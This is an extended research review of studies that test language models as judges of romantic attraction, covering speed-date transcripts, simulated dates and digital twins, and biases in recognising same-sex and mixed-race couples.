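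The last two sources differ in whether they carry over to other people. If Patty has a taste for funny men, a judge could discover it from her past choices and predict that she will like the next funny man she meets. The joke she shares with Tomás would not help the judge predict whether she will like anyone else. Eastwick and colleagues argue that most of the relationship effect comes from the second source. They estimate that matching people on stated ideals or on similarity correlates with attraction at only about 0.10, far too little to explain relationship effects as large as those researchers find. They also argue that shared experiences accumulate as two people spend time together, so private reasons for liking someone gradually replace the standards that everyone shares.

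The first claim is an argument by elimination. It attributes whatever the known kinds of matching don't explain to the pair's unique history, although some of the remainder could come from characteristics that nobody has measured. This problem is most serious for speed dates, where most pairs have only four minutes of history. In the theory's favour, a conversation can take a lucky turn even in four minutes, and neither person's questionnaire would have predicted it.

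One comparison used to support the second claim is weaker than it looks. Eastwick and colleagues note that people's descriptions of themselves predicted 20–25% of the variation in how attractive their speed dates found them, but only 5% of the variation in how satisfied their partners were in more than 11,000 established couples. The speed-dating figure, however, is for each person's average rating from about a dozen dates. Those averages account for only about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings, so the equivalent figure for individual ratings is about 5 or 6%, much the same as for couples. The classmates' ratings are better evidence, because the same people rated each other twice on the same questions. They suggest that the balance does shift, though only modestly over one term.

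### How well could any judge do?

The speed-dating figures give a rough estimate of the limit. Suppose a judge has to say which of two dates Ann liked more. Her general choosiness affects both ratings equally, so only the men's popularity and her special liking for each of them matter. The table assumes these effects follow bell curves and leaves out error in Ann's ratings.

| What the judge knows | How often the judge is right |
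|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Popularity, as predicted from questionnaires | about 55% |
| Everyone's exact popularity | 71–74% |
| Exact popularity, plus what Ann and each man reported just after their date | 75–78% |

The last row includes Ann's own report of how much chemistry she felt, so a judge who only read a transcript would probably do worse. None of these studies tested what an outsider could learn from the words, so we don't know how much worse. Nearly all of the speed-dating data comes from young people meeting someone of the other sex. The limits could be higher in a more varied population, where age or religion would rule out many pairs, and they may differ for people who have known each other for months.

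This makes some complaints against language models unreasonable. A model that is given two profiles and predicts that both users will like the more popular candidate misses whatever is special about each pair, but no known method would have found it from profiles alone. A model given a transcript should be compared with the best that people or other programs can do with the same transcript. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison, because a judge who knew only popularity could be right more than 70% of the time and still know nothing about any pair. Researchers can separate knowledge of popularity from knowledge of the pair by applying the social relations model to the language model's predictions.

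The limit applies to predicting whom someone will be attracted to, which people do poorly even for themselves. It doesn't excuse a model's mistakes about what a user has plainly told it, such as how often she wants to hear from a partner.

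## How well did a language model judge real speed dates, and what did it miss?

The speed-dating study by Matz and colleagues is the most direct test of a language model as a judge of attraction. It used dates from the 2007 events for which Joel and colleagues could not predict from questionnaires who would especially like whom. The daters were undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest, and each date paired a man with a woman. The organisers filmed the dates and professionals transcribed them. Matz and colleagues could link 964 of the 1,039 dates to a transcript, and these transcripts averaged 864 words. In 23% of the dates both people wanted to see each other again, and the judges had to predict these matches.

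The main judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with Claude 3 Opus as a check. In the prompt, the researchers explained that two people were meeting for the first time on a speed date and asked for five ratings from 1 to 9: how likely the two were to say yes to each other and exchange contact information, how much they liked each other, how much they had in common, how similar their personalities were, and how much of a real connection they felt. GPT-4 rated each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged its answers. Four people gave the same ratings after reading 500 randomly chosen transcripts, and a separate group of eighteen watched the videos. The daters had answered equivalent questions straight after each date.

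### How close each judge came

| Judge | Basis for the rating | Correlation with actual matching | How often a matched pair gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Transcript | 0.07 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | Transcript | 0.12 | 58% |
| Human readers | Transcript | 0.13 | 59% |
| Human viewers | Video | 0.31 | 71% |
| The daters | Their own date | 0.50 | 83% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking which of two dates led to a match, when only one did. Guessing would give 50%. The conversion assumes that ratings follow bell curves.

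GPT-4 did slightly better than chance and about as well as people who read the same words. The viewers did much better than either, so a good part of what an outsider can learn about a match is not in the words. Some of their advantage presumably came from seeing how attractive the daters were, which would help them judge popularity but not whether a particular pair would match. The viewers' ratings were also more consistent, scoring 0.92 on the question about matching compared with 0.49 for the readers, where 1 is perfect agreement. If those figures describe the averaged ratings, correcting for the readers' inconsistency would raise their correlation only to about 0.19, so inconsistency explains little of the gap.

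The study can't establish that GPT-4 was a better judge than Claude, because with 964 dates each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.06. The two models' ratings of the chance of a match correlated at only 0.40. The article's text gives their average agreement as 0.71, but its table of correlations contradicts this.

GPT-4 was clearly worse than human readers at judging how the daters had felt. Its five ratings correlated with the daters' own answers at 0.13 to 0.23, averaging 0.16, compared with averages of about 0.33 for the readers and 0.46 for the viewers. The transcripts therefore contained information about the daters' feelings that GPT-4 did not use. However, the readers' better understanding of those feelings did not help them predict matches.

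The correlations offer a clue to why. GPT-4's rating of the chance of a match correlated at 0.12 with matching, but at 0.23 with how much the daters felt they had in common. For the readers, the figures were 0.13 and 0.40. Judges who had only the words seem to have noticed common ground and treated it as attraction. Common ground is a sign of attraction (the daters' own sense of it correlated at 0.33 with matching), but two people can discover they share a major and a home town without wanting to meet again.

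Matz and colleagues also report that GPT-4's rating helped predict matches after they took the daters' own ratings into account (p = .030), while the readers' ratings did not (p = .85). They suggest that GPT-4 picked up cues that were unavailable to both the daters and the readers. The evidence for this is thin because the readers rated only about half of the dates. Their coefficient of 0.03 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which easily includes GPT-4's 0.19.

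The comparison with the daters has a different problem, because the researchers averaged each couple's two ratings. A pair who answered 9 and 1 then looks the same as a pair who answered 5 and 5, although the first pair has almost no chance of matching. GPT-4 may have added only a little information about whether the interest was mutual, which the daters' separate ratings might have supplied just as well.

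### Which cues the judges followed

A judge can fail because good signs are scarce or because she follows bad ones. To tell these apart, Matz and colleagues used the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model a judge cannot observe attraction itself and has to infer it from cues, such as a cheerful tone. Three correlations describe the process. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the outcome, here whether the pair matched. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the judge's rating. Accuracy is the correlation between the rating and the outcome. If a single cue accounted for the whole connection between rating and outcome, then:

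accuracy = cue utilisation × cue validity

A judge gains nothing from following a worthless cue closely, or from a valid cue that she ignores.

To measure cues, the researchers ran the transcripts through LIWC, a program that counts words in 117 categories. These are some of the categories that GPT-4's ratings of a match followed most closely:

| Feature of the transcript | Utilisation by GPT-4 | Utilisation by human judges | Validity |
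|---|---|---|---|
| Negations ("not", "never") | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Positive tone ("good", "new") | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Positive emotion ("happy", "hope") | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Focus on the present ("is", "can") | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| Certainty ("really", "of course") | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 relied heavily on positive tone, which had almost nothing to do with matching. By the formula above, that cue alone would give an accuracy of 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.01. Word count was a better guide, and human judges relied on it more than GPT-4 did. Alone, it would give human judges an accuracy of about 0.05 and GPT-4 about 0.03. Positive emotion, a narrower category than positive tone, was a weak but valid sign of matching. The article's discussion at one point gives positive tone's figure of 0.05 for positive emotion, which understates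 how useful positive emotion was.

GPT-4 relied most on negations (words such as "not" and "never"), which it treated as a bad sign even though they correlated slightly with matching. Human judges made the same mistake, but much more weakly. Negations can also come up in a warm conversation, as when two students discover that neither of them has ever liked parties.

Matz and colleagues found that only five of the categories GPT-4 used were reliably connected with matching, including positive emotion, the number of words and references to social behaviour. GPT-4 also used about twenty categories that were not. Human judges made five of the same errors, including several of the largest, such as relying on positive tone, but the other errors appear to be specific to GPT-4.

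About a dozen valid categories had no reliable connection with GPT-4's ratings. Dates with more talk of money or work led to fewer matches, but GPT-4's ratings reflected neither pattern. The human judges also missed the pattern for money but, according to the researchers' table, picked up on the one for work. Dates with more question marks in the transcript also led to fewer matches. This is surprising because earlier speed-dating research linked follow-up questions to liking, but a count of question marks can't distinguish real curiosity from interview-style questioning.

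With 117 categories and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about six seem connected with matching, so the result for any one category is uncertain. The categories also account for only a small part of GPT-4's ratings. A statistical model trained on half of the dates to predict those ratings from the word counts explained about 12% of the variation in the other half.

### What the model gave as its reasons

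To find out what else GPT-4 was responding to, the researchers asked it to explain each prediction step by step. They then had a model sort the reasons in the first 100 explanations into types, and dropped the types that a transcript could not show, such as body language. This left thirteen indicators, including humour, flirtation, common interests and moments of tension, and GPT-4 rated every transcript on each one.

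Twelve of the thirteen reasons in GPT-4's explanations correlated with its predictions, and ten correlated with actual matching. Humour had the strongest correlation with matching, followed by flirtation and talk of meeting again. But GPT-4 cited other reasons more often, including mutual engagement, which was the weakest of the ten, and the smoothness of the conversation, which had no reliable connection with matching.

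Together, the thirteen ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in matching as GPT-4's direct prediction did. The comparison favours the ratings, because the researchers weighted them using data on which pairs had matched, while GPT-4 made its direct prediction without that information. They also fitted and assessed the weights on the same dates, so the advantage might shrink on new ones. Even so, GPT-4's ratings seem to have contained useful information that its direct prediction left out, as with the flight-booking models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined.

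A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation. Doubling that share would raise the correlation to only about 0.17, well below the viewers' 0.31.

### Did GPT-4 overlook individual preference?

Matz and colleagues had warned of two failures, and their results give some support to the first, the repetition of stereotypical patterns. GPT-4 rated the dates as if it held a popular theory that on a good date the talk is cheerful and smooth and the two people have a lot in common. Parts of that theory are true, but GPT-4 gave too much weight to the weak parts. Its ratings also agreed better with those of human judges, at between 0.21 and 0.35, than with the daters' own reports, which fits the idea that it shares ordinary people's beliefs about romance. These beliefs are stereotypes only in a loose sense, because they are about conversations rather than about women, men or any other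 group.

The results don't show whether GPT-4 also had the second failure, overlooking idiosyncratic preferences. The cues it missed, like those it overrated, are averages over all couples. A judge who learned that talk of money is a bad sign would have a better general rule, but she would still misjudge two economics students who enjoy arguing about interest rates. To show that GPT-4 overlooked a preference, researchers would need a case where one dater revealed an unusual taste and GPT-4 predicted the usual reaction anyway, and the study did not look for such cases.

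GPT-4 was also asked only how likely the two people were to say yes to each other, so it gave one number per date and no separate prediction for each person. A low number would be right whether Ann was delighted and Bo was bored or the other way around. The people who watched the videos rated the man and the woman separately, but the researchers averaged those ratings.

We also don't know what information produced GPT-4's small success. A student who talks easily may be popular with everyone, and GPT-4 could have detected that from any of the student's dates. The correlation of 0.12 could come entirely from slight accuracy about who is popular, without any ability to predict who suits whom. The researchers could have checked this by applying the social relations model to GPT-4's ratings, but they did not.

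### Newer models, sound and video

Matz and colleagues released their study in June 2024 and revised it in April 2025. The two models they used are now several generations old. Matz and colleagues expected accuracy to rise considerably once models could use tone of voice and body language. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a newer model or given a model the recordings of these dates, but researchers have run similar tests on conversations that were not dates.

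Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used CANDOR, a collection of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered questions about how the call had gone. Four open models rated 1,636 of these calls. With the best prompt for each model, the highest correlation with the participants' own judgments was 0.28 from text alone and 0.32 with audio. Adding audio improved one model's ratings and worsened those of the two others that could use it. When the models chose which of two ordinary calls had gone better, they were right less than 70% of the time, while choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time. The number of words was also one of the more valid cues in the speed-dating study.

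Video has helped people more than it has helped models. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models and panels of about 90 people could tell from 20-second clips of 96 pairs whether the two people already knew each other. Each pair was discussing a playful either-or question, so the topic revealed little about whether they did.

| | Text | Audio | Video with sound |
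|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| Majority vote of the human panel | 51% | 64% | 72% |

The best models were about as accurate as the panels, with no statistically reliable differences between them. Individual people became more accurate when sound was added and again when pictures were added, but the best model's score did not rise with pictures. With audio, that model recognised 94% of the strangers but only 40% of the pairs who knew each other, because it answered "strangers" most of the time. A model that does this can be right fairly often overall and still miss most of the cases a matchmaker would care about.

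*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) reports higher correlations for newer commercial models, which rated the rapport in conversations between people and robots. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.67 from text alone. Adding sound and video brought Gemini's ratings closer to the true values on average, but its correlation fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63. These figures don't show that a current model would do better on the speed dates, because rapport with a robot is too different from attraction between two students. Together with the other two studies, they suggest that adding sound and pictures to a model would not by itself close the gap between 0.12 and the viewers' 0.31.

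### Simulating the date instead

Some researchers have language models simulate a date before the two people meet. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) used 8,378 records of four-minute dates that Columbia University researchers collected between 2002 and 2004. One model turned each participant's questionnaire into a persona, a 300- to 500-word description of their personality, goals and tastes. A second model, Mistral-Nemo, played both people, writing private thoughts and public replies for each. An "observer" model then read the personas and the conversation and rated the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10. Another version, called "mixed" below, combined this rating with ratings from the two simulated daters.

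The comparison methods were logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and a simple measure of how similar the two profiles were.

| Method | F1, information from before the date | AUC, information from before the date | F1, with information from the date added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Profile similarity | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
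| Simulated date, observer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Simulated date, mixed | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

AUC is the share of cases in which a method ranks a matched pair above an unmatched one, so 0.60 means 60%. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found. F1 can make a poor method look better than it is. If half of the tested dates were matches, a program that called every date a match would have an F1 of 0.67.

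Shang and colleagues write that their methods outperformed the comparison methods. Using only information from before the date, though, the observer and logistic regression were effectively tied, with the observer 0.01 better on one measure and 0.01 worse on the other. Adding information from the date put the observer 0.06 ahead, but only because the regression got worse. More information should not make a prediction worse, so that drop probably reflects chance or a poorly fitted regression.

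The tie makes sense because a simulated date contains only what the persona and the model's general knowledge put into it. If Ann's questionnaire doesn't mention that constant cheerfulness tires her, the model playing Ann has no basis for portraying her as tired by a cheerful date. Simulation may draw out implications of a profile that a regression misses, but it can't supply facts about Ann that the profile lacks. The model will probably fill those gaps with what people like her usually do.

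Shang and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they present as a guarantee that better models will lead to better matches. In simplified form:

prediction error ≤ L₁ε + L₂δ

Here ε is the largest gap between the real and simulated person's probabilities of doing the same thing in the same situation. If Ruth would move abroad for a partner with probability 0.9 and the model playing her would do so with probability 0.6, then ε is at least 0.3. The other term, δ, measures how unpredictable people are at the few critical moments assumed to decide how a relationship turns out. L₁ and L₂ are constants. The error shrinks to zero as ε and δ do.

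If the errors are small enough, the predicted rankings of partners are also correct. Suppose Ruth's true compatibility is 0.70 with one man and 0.60 with another. If no estimate is off by more than 0.04, the first man scores at least 0.66 and the second at most 0.64, so the first still ranks higher. When everyone's rankings are correct, an algorithm can find the stable matching, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

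The theorem assumes a small ε, which means that the model already imitates this particular person. A sceptic would doubt that, and the proof gives no reason to expect it. If the model plays Ruth as a typical woman of her age, ε is large wherever she is unusual.

Perfect imitation of a conversation would not be enough either. The proof compares the observer's ratings of a simulated conversation with its ratings of the real one, and treats a weighted sum of the real conversation's ratings as the couple's true compatibility. In the speed-dating study, GPT-4 read the real conversations, so there was no imitation error, yet its ratings correlated with matching at only 0.12.

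Shang and colleagues also tested their method on 170 married or divorced couples who had answered 54 questions about trust, conflict and shared values. The model put each simulated couple through crises such as a job offer far from home. Logistic regression on the answers alone reached an AUC of 1.00, while the observer reached 0.92. The observer had both the survey answers and the simulated crises, so its score doesn't show that the crises contributed anything.

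A more elaborate simulation of the Columbia dates produced a higher figure that is hard to interpret. *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to build an agent for each of 551 participants, with separate components for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals. It reports 77.8% accuracy in predicting matches, against 69.1% for the best of the other language-model systems tested. Accuracy is a poor measure when most dates don't lead to a match. At the 2007 events, where 23% did, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 77% of the time. *Cognibit* (2026) compares the 77.8% with the 75.3% that a logistic regression reached on the same data, though the regression used ratings that participants gave after meeting.

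Simulated daters can also reproduce average differences between groups without predicting who will like whom. In a chapter of *Three Essays on Dating and Marriage Using Deep Learning*, simulated men put more weight on looks and simulated women on intelligence, as in the real speed-dating experiment being simulated. According to the chapter's abstract, the predicted matches were also in line with the real data. But a model could reproduce the average difference by giving every man the same taste, so matching that average is not evidence that the model captures individual preferences.

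### Who liked the other more?

The test that comes closest to filling the gap left by the speed-dating study used first conversations rather than dates. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew on the CANDOR video calls, after which participants had rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers set aside 355 calls between 710 people and built a digital twin of each person, a model that tries to answer as that person would, using data from a questionnaire and excerpts of the person's other calls. Each pair's twins then held four simulated conversations, and Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, rated how much the pair liked each other.

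| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the pair's average liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Simulated conversations | 0.28 |
| The real conversation | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from each person's other calls | 0.33 |

The model judged almost as well from the simulated conversations as from the real one, and the simulations carried some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked. These simulations had an advantage over those in *Love First, Know Later* because the twins worked from samples of how each person really talks. When the researchers gave the model a simulated conversation between a different pair, the correlation disappeared. Simulation worked less well in a similar test on negotiations, where the model's ratings correlated with liking at 0.52 when it read the real exchange and at 0.16 when it read a simulated one.

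The correlation of 0.32 with liking is well above GPT-4's 0.13 on the speed dates. But the calls were longer, nobody was choosing a partner, and the models differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is progress.

Average liking measures whether a conversation went well, which a judge can recognise without knowing either person's tastes. Ye and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model could tell which person liked the other more. After reading the real call, it was right in 53–54% of the pairs whose ratings differed, which is not reliably better than guessing. Its ratings did reflect some information about the individual, since a rating it gave on one person's behalf agreed slightly better with that person's own rating than with the partner's. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the personal data.

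Past ratings were a slightly better guide. Predictions based only on how each person had rated earlier partners were right 56% of the time. A twin given its owner's average past rating was right 58% of the time after a simulated conversation, and was the only version of the twin that reliably beat chance. But the model relied too heavily on that average. When the researchers gave it another person's average before it read a real call, its predictions of individual ratings became almost useless.

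The twin could have reached even 58% without understanding anyone's taste. A person who rates everyone highly will often be the one who liked the other more, which is an actor effect rather than a relationship effect. Each participant had only one to three earlier ratings, enough to suggest how generously they rate but hardly enough to show what kind of person they like.

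## Do models recognise same-sex and mixed-race couples as readily as others?

Every date in the speed-dating study by Matz and colleagues paired a man with a woman, so the study could not show whether GPT-4 judges same-sex couples equally well. A model can misjudge a couple before it assesses their feelings, for example by assuming that two men are friends. Researchers can check for this mistake with a swap test, in which they change only a name, pronoun or stated gender and see whether the model's answer changes. If a model calls a conversation between Jack and Meredith romantic but calls the same conversation between Jack and Logan friendly, the change of name caused the different answer.

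### The same dialogue with different names

Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, tested this on film scripts. They gave 327 dialogues, each between a man and a woman, to three small models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B). The models chose each pair's relationship from a list of 13, which included siblings, friends and colleagues. Only lovers, spouses and courting couples counted as romantic.

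For the gender test, the researchers used only the 271 dialogues without obvious gender cues such as "sir" or "father". They collected up to 30 first names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), ranging from names given only to boys to names given only to girls. They then tested every pair of names within each group. Names are imperfect signals of gender and race, but changing them lets researchers vary the speakers' apparent gender and race without altering the rest of the conversation. The main measure was recall, the share of romantic pairs that the model labels romantic.

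All three models had lower recall when both names suggested the same gender, and the lowest recall for two men. The lower recall for two men may partly come from an association between women and romance. When the researchers named only one speaker and called the other "X", Llama 2 7B had a recall of 0.69 if the named speaker was a White woman and 0.64 if a White man. The difference was under 0.02 in the other two models.

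The main objection is that screenwriters wrote all the romantic dialogues for a man and a woman. A wife's lines might sound odd coming from a man, and the model might react to that rather than to the pairing of two men. Sancheti and colleagues tested this by swapping both genders, giving the man's lines to a woman's name and the woman's lines to a man's. If mismatched lines were the problem, recall should have dropped even further, because the swap creates two mismatches and a same-sex pair creates only one, but it hardly changed. The swap addresses the mismatch between speakers and lines, but the test included no romantic dialogue written for two men or two women, and real same-sex couples may talk differently from the couples in these scripts.

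### Is the lower recall a mistake?

A model's recall rises when it uses the romantic label more freely, even if it can't tell lovers from friends. The table shows how often each model used the label when the researchers replaced both names with "X" and "Y". The last column is calculated from the recall and precision (the share of a model's romantic labels that are correct) they report.

| Model | Romantic dialogues labelled romantic (recall) | Other dialogues labelled romantic |
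|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 15% |

Llama 2 7B barely distinguished romantic from non-romantic dialogues, and the other two models missed most of the romances even when no names were given. Llama 2 7B's precision stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 whatever the names. Nearly four in five of the dialogues were romantic, so labelling them at random would have given a precision close to the lower figure. Two men's names therefore made this model less likely to label any dialogue romantic, by roughly the same proportion whether or not the speakers were a couple, which is a different fault from misreading particular conversations.

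Base rates could justify a lower recall for same-sex pairs when the evidence of romance is weak, but not when it is strong. Suppose that half of the man–woman pairs in films are couples but only one in twenty of the same-sex pairs, and that a conversation is ten times as likely between lovers as between other people. By Bayes' rule, the chance of romance is 91% for a man and a woman and 34% for two men, so a judge who wanted to be right as often as possible would call only the man and woman a couple. But if the speakers are planning their wedding, and that conversation is 200 times as likely between lovers, the chances are over 99% and 91%, and the judge should call both pairs couples.

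By this standard, the models erred if they missed same-sex couples whose words made the relationship clear, but the study did not separate clear dialogues from ambiguous ones. Sancheti and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which changing the names should not significantly alter a fair and robust model's predictions, because the words matter more than the names. The choice of standard matters in practice because a model that follows the base rates correctly would still overlook more same-sex couples than others.

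### Asian names and mixed-race pairs

In a second test, the researchers used 80 names, ten for women and ten for men from each of the four groups. They always paired a woman's name with a man's and varied only the race that the names suggested. Llama 2 7B had its lowest recall, 0.68, when both names were Asian, and pairs with one Asian name also scored low. Among the other three groups, mixed pairs scored about as well as pairs from the same group, so there was no strong penalty for mixed-race couples as such.

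Sancheti and colleagues suspected that the figure for Asian couples was low because the model could not distinguish Asian women's names from men's, rather than because of prejudice. To check, they trained a simple classifier to predict a name's gender from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each word in its context. On names it had not seen, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time for White names, 96.4% for Black names and 80.5% for Hispanic names. For Asian names it was right 53.3% of the time, slightly below the 54.2% it would have scored by always guessing the more common gender. A similar classifier could recover race for all four groups, so the representations identified the names as Asian but held little usable information about their gender.

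This may help explain the low recall, because the model seems to treat a man's name beside a woman's as a sign of romance. Thuy is a woman and Tuan is a man, but a model that can't infer this from their names lacks that sign. Its recall for two Asian names was also close to the 0.71 it reached on the same dialogues without names, as one would expect if it could infer little about gender from the names.

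The probe is still weak evidence. It used only 20 Asian names, nearly all Vietnamese, so each classifier was trained on 14 names and tested on the other six, and accuracy varied by about 13 points between splits. Japanese or Indian names might give a different result. The researchers could also have tested their explanation directly by telling the model that Thuy is a woman and checking whether recall rose, but they did not. The model would overlook a Vietnamese American couple more often under either explanation, but the remedies would differ.

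### When the text settles who the couple are

Translation can remove the doubt that film dialogue leaves about a relationship. The Spanish word "su" means both "his" and "her", so a translator into English has to take the gender from the rest of the sentence. In "la abogada besó a su esposa", the lawyer is grammatically feminine, so the correct translation is "the lawyer kissed her wife". In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) built as many as 3,000 such sentences in each of Spanish, French and Italian and ran them through the translation services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

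Amazon's service did best, choosing the right pronoun in 100% of sentences about different-gender couples and 51% of those about same-gender couples. Across the services, accuracy on same-gender couples was 15% when the subject was a judge and 66% when it was an athlete. The relationship word mattered even more. With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct pronoun were about one-twentieth as high for "husband" or "wife" as for "fiancé" or "fiancée".

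These errors are harder to excuse than the ones on film dialogue because the sentence states the lawyer's gender. A system that writes "his wife" has replaced that gender with the one that fits the usual pattern, and the rarity of same-sex couples doesn't justify the change. However, the services were translation systems rather than general chat models, and their makers may have improved them since 2023.

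More recent general models make similar errors at least occasionally. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as news reports or as humour. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o's version has Eli waiting for "her husband". In another, a writer of unstated gender is about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife". Gemini added that Kelsey would make "an honest man" of the writer. GPT-4o probably turned a gay couple into a straight one, while Gemini assumed the most common kind of couple where the text left the writer's gender open. Kotek and colleagues give no separate rate for such cases, but these and several other kinds of error together made up 2.2% of the data. When a text gave the main character a gendered pronoun, the models changed that person's gender less than 5% of the time.

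### Couples in generated stories

When language models invent a couple for a love story, they almost always choose a man and a woman. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected stories from five leading models of 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for everyday scenes, such as two American romantic partners going on a date, and did not specify gender. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about anyone other than a man and a woman. Most real couples are also a man and a woman, but the models exaggerated this pattern. Couples of two women appeared at about 0.28 times their share in census figures, and couples of two non-binary people at 0.04 times theirs.

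Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, found much the same in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. He asked it for short, realistic love stories about a nurse and had three other models classify 201 of them. None was about a same-sex couple, and the nurse was almost always called Sarah. If 1% of the model's stories were about same-sex couples, a sample of this size would still include none about one time in eight, so this result alone does not prove that same-sex couples were underrepresented.

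The results were more informative when Rios-Sialer supplied the opening words. After "At the altar, the nurse and her partner", the average score for a same-sex couple was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing "her" to "his" raised it to 0.199. Both openings contain "partner", so that word alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to associate male nurses, but not female ones, with being gay, which is a stereotype about an occupation as much as about couples. In some stories there was no male nurse, because the model introduced a new man and made the nurse the woman he loves.

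People also default to straight couples. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants wrote a story about a wedding with the help of predictive text. They mostly wrote about a man and a woman, and suggestions of a same-sex partner did not reliably change this. A model that makes the same choice for nearly every user can leave same-sex couples out of far more stories than any one writer could.

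### Can the bias reverse?

In one experiment, models assigned minority orientations to most of the people they described. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 write five profiles for each of 100 popular American first names per gender. The table shows the orientation each model assigned most often.

| Model | Men's names | Women's names |
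|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Homosexual (89%) | Bisexual (69%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Homosexual (60%) | Bisexual (89%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Homosexual (80%) | Bisexual (81%) |
| Command R+ | Homosexual (77%) | Homosexual (81%) |

Stewart and Mihalcea cite an estimate that about 5.6% of the US population is LGBTQ. The models' results were therefore very far from the population share, and they erred in the opposite direction from those of the story-writing models.

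The prompt probably explains much of the high share of people described as gay or bisexual. It required each 200-word description to mention the person's sexual orientation, then had the model fill in a form that offered heterosexual, homosexual or bisexual as options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing options may have led models to choose ones they would otherwise have ignored. But the list can't fully explain the result, because choosing from it at random would make 67% of people gay or bisexual, and GPT-4o mini reached 93% for men's names and 89% for women's. Reporting bias may also contribute. People rarely write that someone is heterosexual, so when training text mentions a person's orientation, it may usually be a minority one. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that the people who rated answers during tuning may have favoured inclusive ones, but they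 tested neither idea.

Stating a person's generation instead of giving a name could reverse the result again. When the prompt asked for a Baby Boomer, all four models made 98–100% of people heterosexual. GPT-4o mini made every Millennial gay or bisexual. When given names typical of Baby Boomers and no stated generation, the same model made only 18% of people heterosexual.

So the direction of the bias depends on the task. Models that leave gay couples out of love stories may still overrepresent gay people when filling in a form that includes sexual orientation. Neither result shows how they would interpret a real conversation between two men. The profile study involved no couples, so it doesn't show that newer models have overcorrected in recognising them.

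A model can give too much weight to a user's orientation even when the user has stated it. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had four open models play people with different identities in ordinary situations. When asked about holiday plans, Gemma 3 playing a heterosexual-sounding "cis man" (a man whose gender matches his sex at birth) described a small gathering with his ageing parents. Playing a gay man, it complained that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". That reply is plausible on its own, but across the experiment the models steered conversations with queer characters towards identity far more often than those with other characters. Models playing doctors also disproportionately discussed sexual health or gender transition with queer patients. The contrast was weaker in letters of recommendation, where the models wrote about largely the same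 topics for everyone.

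## What do models look for when they rate or choose partners?

Language models agree closely with one another about who is likable. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 34 models rate 12 invented students for social attraction, meaning how pleasant each would be as a friend or companion. Social attraction isn't romantic, but a matchmaker has to judge it too. The profiles described things like each student's warmth, how they handled conflict and whether they gave as much as they took. The researchers designed four students to be attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. Each model rated every student three times on a scale from 1 to 7.

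The average ratings were 6.16 for the attractive students, 4.70 for the mixed ones and 2.93 for the unattractive ones, and every model put the three groups in that order. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several judges agree on a ranking, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.948. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, but this did not affect W, which depends only on the order.

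### How much of the agreement comes from the design?

The three groups alone would produce most of this figure. If every model ranked the four attractive students first, the four mixed ones next and the four unattractive ones last, but ordered the students within each group at random, W would still be about 0.90. The result therefore shows mainly that the models recognised the groups the researchers had built. It provides much less evidence about whether they would agree on which of two pleasant people is more pleasant.

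Real dating profiles are harder to sort because few people reveal that they are contemptuous or aggressive towards others, as some of the unattractive students were. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may have presented social cues more clearly than real introductions do. They also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the first drafts, which may have put the cues into wording that models easily recognise.

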